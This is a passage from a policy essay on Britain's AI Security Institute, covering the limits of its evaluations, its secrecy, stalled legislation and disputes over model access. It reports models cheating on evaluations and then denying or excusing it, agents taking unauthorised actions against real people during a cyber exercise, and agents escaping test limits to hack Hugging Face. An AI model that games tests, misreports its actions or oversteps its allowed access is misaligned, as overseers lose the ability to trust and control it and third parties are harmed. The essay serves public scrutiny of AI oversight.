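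Safeguards of this kind offer less protection once a similar model is available with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays that small, a worrying result on a closed model gives the government only a few months' warning.

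### What the tests can't show

Irving told TIME that the institute never certifies a model as safe because the science is not yet strong enough to rule out danger. Testers know that a model can do a dangerous task if it succeeds, but if it fails, they may just not have tried hard enough.

Low scores on the institute's tests are weaker evidence than high ones, because a model can fail tasks it is able to do. The institute normally runs each task ten times, and a model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Scores also depend on the tools that testers give a model. After two weeks of work on the software around one leading model, the institute raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. A determined attacker might find further improvements.

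High scores can mislead too, because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. All five models in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it didn't help much, since their answers often either failed to acknowledge the cheating or described it as allowed. AISI's staff read the records of each test by hand and believe no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. They also expect cheating to become harder to catch.

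Testing can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cyber exercise run 122 times using several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Ilott and Leung had presented measurement as the sensible response to fear, and did not discuss the risk that the tests themselves could cause harm.

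The institute has done least to answer the objection that its secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its findings. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers of the May 2024 results could not tell which models the colours stood for, or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. TIME added that the institute often does not disclose whether companies have acted on its findings.

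AISI says it withholds details of its tests because people could use them to manipulate the tests. Ilott and Leung add that the results often contain sensitive material, and TIME reported that the institute also cites the companies' intellectual property. There is good reason to keep the questions secret, since a public question can end up in a model's training data and the model may then answer it from memory. Some questions could also help the people the institute is worried about.

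These arguments are much weaker as reasons for hiding the names of models. Anonymity mainly spares the companies embarrassment, and it prevents customers and Parliament from knowing which products did badly. The institute has become more open. It published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 and has named many models in 2026, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* did not name the models behind its results.

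A trusted outsider could check the secret material without publishing it. In May 2024 AISI said it was setting up an external panel to review its future publications, but such a panel would not cover unpublished results. After the incident in 2026, the institute said it intended to have METR (the testing group formerly called ARC Evals) carry out an independent review. If it did the same for its unpublished evaluations, the public would still have to take the details on trust, but would not have to rely on AISI's word alone.

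## What governments do with the test results

Ilott and Leung hoped that AISI's tests would help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". In their anniversary essay, they argue that no country can make AI safe by acting alone, because people all over the world use a model once a company releases it. Ilott and Leung wanted governments to settle most of their response before an emergency. Governments would first agree on what the science shows about the dangers. They would then set "red lines", things that no AI model should be able to do without protections in place. They would keep testing new models to see how close the best ones were to a line, and act together as a model approached it.

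Officials can only use a red line if they turn it into a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger measures are required. For example, governments could agree that no company should release a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself, unless its safeguards stop the public from using it that way. AISI could then design a test for that ability, and a developer whose model showed it would know that it needed those safeguards before release. Without such an agreement, officials with a worrying result have to argue about what it means while the company prepares its launch.

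Good thresholds are hard to set. A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, so a cautious government would set the threshold some way below the level it fears. But if it sets the threshold too low, it will delay harmless models.

### The scientific report and the Seoul commitments

Governments have made the most progress on agreeing on the science. After the Bletchley summit, Britain launched an independent international review of the evidence on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio chairs the drafting team, which draws on experts from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. AISI provides the secretariat. An interim report came out in May 2024 and a full one in 2025.

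British ministers have made some use of the new report. In a letter to Parliament in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, cited it as a reason to consider that AI models might themselves become a danger, even if nobody misused them. A minister who can cite such a report doesn't first have to prove that the worry deserves to be taken seriously, but the report doesn't commit any government to act.

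Setting the red lines was a task for the second AI Safety Summit, which Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. There, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities without appropriate protections. The two areas named in the text were attacks with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The text set no thresholds for these abilities, and six months later Ilott and Leung were still working with other governments, companies and academics "to flesh out specific thresholds".

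Also at Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. AISI planned a conference where the companies could compare their safety policies. Under this approach, each company writes its own policy and can change the risk thresholds it sets.

By late 2026 Britain still had no agreed thresholds. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, the first being the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The House of Commons committee thought that the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. So when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest cyber test a few weeks later, the result was alarming, but Britain had no threshold to judge it against.

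### Working with the Americans

AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 so that the two could test models in compatible ways. They ran several joint exercises and began work on a common classification of risks. By that November, ten such institutes belonged to an International Network that was about to hold its first meeting.

The idea has continued to spread, and in May 2026 The Star listed Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes. Australia had opened its own that year, after Leung travelled there to meet government leaders. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, much less than AISI. The number of institutes shows that governments want this kind of expertise, but it is little evidence of whether they would act together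 if one of them found a dangerous model.

For a while in 2026, Britain seemed to be leading the Americans. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and security experts widely cited its findings. The next month, The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, and that these rules had some similarities to the British approach.

American interest in vetting then became a problem for AISI. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). In September the White House asked the two developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From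 British Testers* (2026), said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026) quoted another reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

AISI may already have been having trouble getting access to models. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

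The White House soon backed down. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

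The interruption lasted 17 days. AISI often has little time with a model before its release, so a delay that long could prevent any testing before launch. The dispute came five months after the Mythos tests, perhaps the institute's greatest success, which suggests that a good record doesn't guarantee access.

### The law that has not arrived

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even the access companies grant is incomplete. The Star reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained.

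In November 2024 Ilott and Leung said that putting the institute on a statutory footing would clarify how developers should work with it and help give it "the power and independence" it needed. Two years later, the government does not appear to have introduced a bill to do so.

Keir Starmer's government promised new AI laws when it took office in July 2024, but soon delayed them. ThePrint quoted an investor, Nathan Benaich, who expected AI companies to be "breathing a sigh of relief". *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the planned bill would have made companies' voluntary promises to submit models for testing legally binding. By March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, was warning that ministers might be holding the bill back to please the Trump administration.

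Ministers then became vaguer. In April 2026, Narayan said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, a financial regulator, for example, would oversee a bank's use of AI, but nobody would regulate the development of the underlying model. A minister told the House of Lords in January that AISI's findings would inform these regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

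Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. But much of the evidence about frontier models comes from AISI, which can only collect it before release if the companies agree. If a company stopped cooperating, it would therefore be harder to show that cooperation should be compulsory.

A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 put ministers under more pressure. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah then asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee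 calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) explained the danger by citing AISI's estimate of how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing. But Narayan did not commit to a new law on frontier models in the following weeks. Writing to the business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

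The measures ministers announced on 12 October were mostly defensive. The government would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, after two pilots helped fix more than a thousand. It would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. These are sensible responses to AISI's cyber results, and better reporting would close one of the gaps the MPs identified, but the measures would not give AISI a right to test models.

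The business committee questioned officials the next day. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In its November report, the committee called for powers over model access and to stop dangerous releases.

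### Expertise and power

Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, who write about AI policy, think that AISI has been highly effective but can no longer take its early access to models for granted. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), they advise it to do more work that does not depend on this access, such as helping British firms that check AI systems and supporting research on how to verify claims about those systems.

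Dependence on goodwill could also lead the institute to go easy on companies in public, because they can refuse the next test. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. AISI has published plenty of unflattering results, though it has often left out the names of the models, as we would expect if it were worried about upsetting the companies.

The counterargument is that Britain would have even less influence without the institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight, but does have recognised expertise. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reports that Imogen Stead and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have also argued that Britain's work on frontier safety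 gives it soft power.

Some companies seem to value that expertise. Narayan told Parliament in April that AISI's findings had led to "tangible changes" to models before release. Xander Davies, who leads a team of the institute's testers, told the New York Times, in the article The Star reprinted, that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. Both have an interest in saying so, but companies would probably not keep submitting models if they got nothing from the tests.

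In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compared the situation with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government created a four-person inspectorate to enforce them. Narayan argued that a law needs experts behind it. This is a good argument for having AISI, but it doesn't support leaving AISI as it is, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI's experts do not.

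So expertise and legal power are not really alternatives. Ritchie and colleagues themselves propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, and that regulator would need staff who understand AI models.

A British law would still have limits. The business committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could presumably make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the White House had told OpenAI to withhold a model and British law had told it to hand the model over, OpenAI might have launched later in Britain or not at all. A statutory right of access would help most when a company was reluctant and the US government didn't object, so it would have been less useful in September 2026.

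### From safety to security

Ministers have also changed which risks they want AISI to study. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the letter to Parliament ten days later, he said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said other government programmes were covering. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study the criminal misuse of AI.

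The change was partly one of emphasis, because weapons and cyber-attacks had been central to AISI's tests from the start. Kyle also kept the risk of people losing control of AI models within the institute's remit. But work like its 2024 test of career advice for richer and poorer teenagers no longer fits its brief.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, was concerned instead with AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, at a time when AI companies were starting to sell frontier models for military use. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the prospect that AISI might investigate the risks of this, but warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could make these systems seem ready for military use when they were not. Khlaaf called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships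 with industry.

AISI's refusal to certify any model as safe partly addresses this criticism. But a defence ministry could still treat a favourable test result as approval, whatever AISI said about the test's limits. AISI also cannot easily meet the demand for insulation while it relies on the companies for access.

Ilott was still the institute's director when its name changed, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the change. The anniversary essay now has a neutral note about the new name at the top.

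### AISI at the centre of government

On 24 July 2026, Andy Burnham's government confirmed that responsibility for AISI would move again, this time to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same office includes the new AI Taskforce, which is responsible for getting the public sector to adopt AI. Narayan leads the taskforce, and Ilott now works there.

The move puts AISI closer to the people who can act on its findings, and also to people whose job is to promote AI. In his previous post at DSIT, Ilott had already been responsible for both AI opportunities and AISI.

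An official whose success depends on more people using AI has a reason to play down a worrying test. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. None of the critics discussed here has made this objection to Ilott's brief, though Khlaaf's call for independence comes close. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI should not lead the introduction of AI into public services, but their worry is that this would overstretch its staff.

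There are also arguments for the combination. Kyle argued that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without dealing with its risks, and the business committee made a similar argument about public trust. AISI also has no power to grant or refuse licences, so a conflicted official has fewer decisions to distort. I think the objection would be much stronger if Parliament gave AISI the power to stop a release.

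For now, Parliament's main way of checking on the institute is to question its staff, and in the summer of 2026 the business committee struggled to arrange a meeting. It asked in July and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI offered a date during the parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute was changing both its director and its department at the time, which may innocently explain the delay. But it has a particular duty to appear when MPs ask, because it keeps many of its results private.

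De Zoete appeared before the committee on 13 October, after representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Geoffrey Irving also gave evidence, but by then he was chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution. The witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) also includes Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, but not Ilott.
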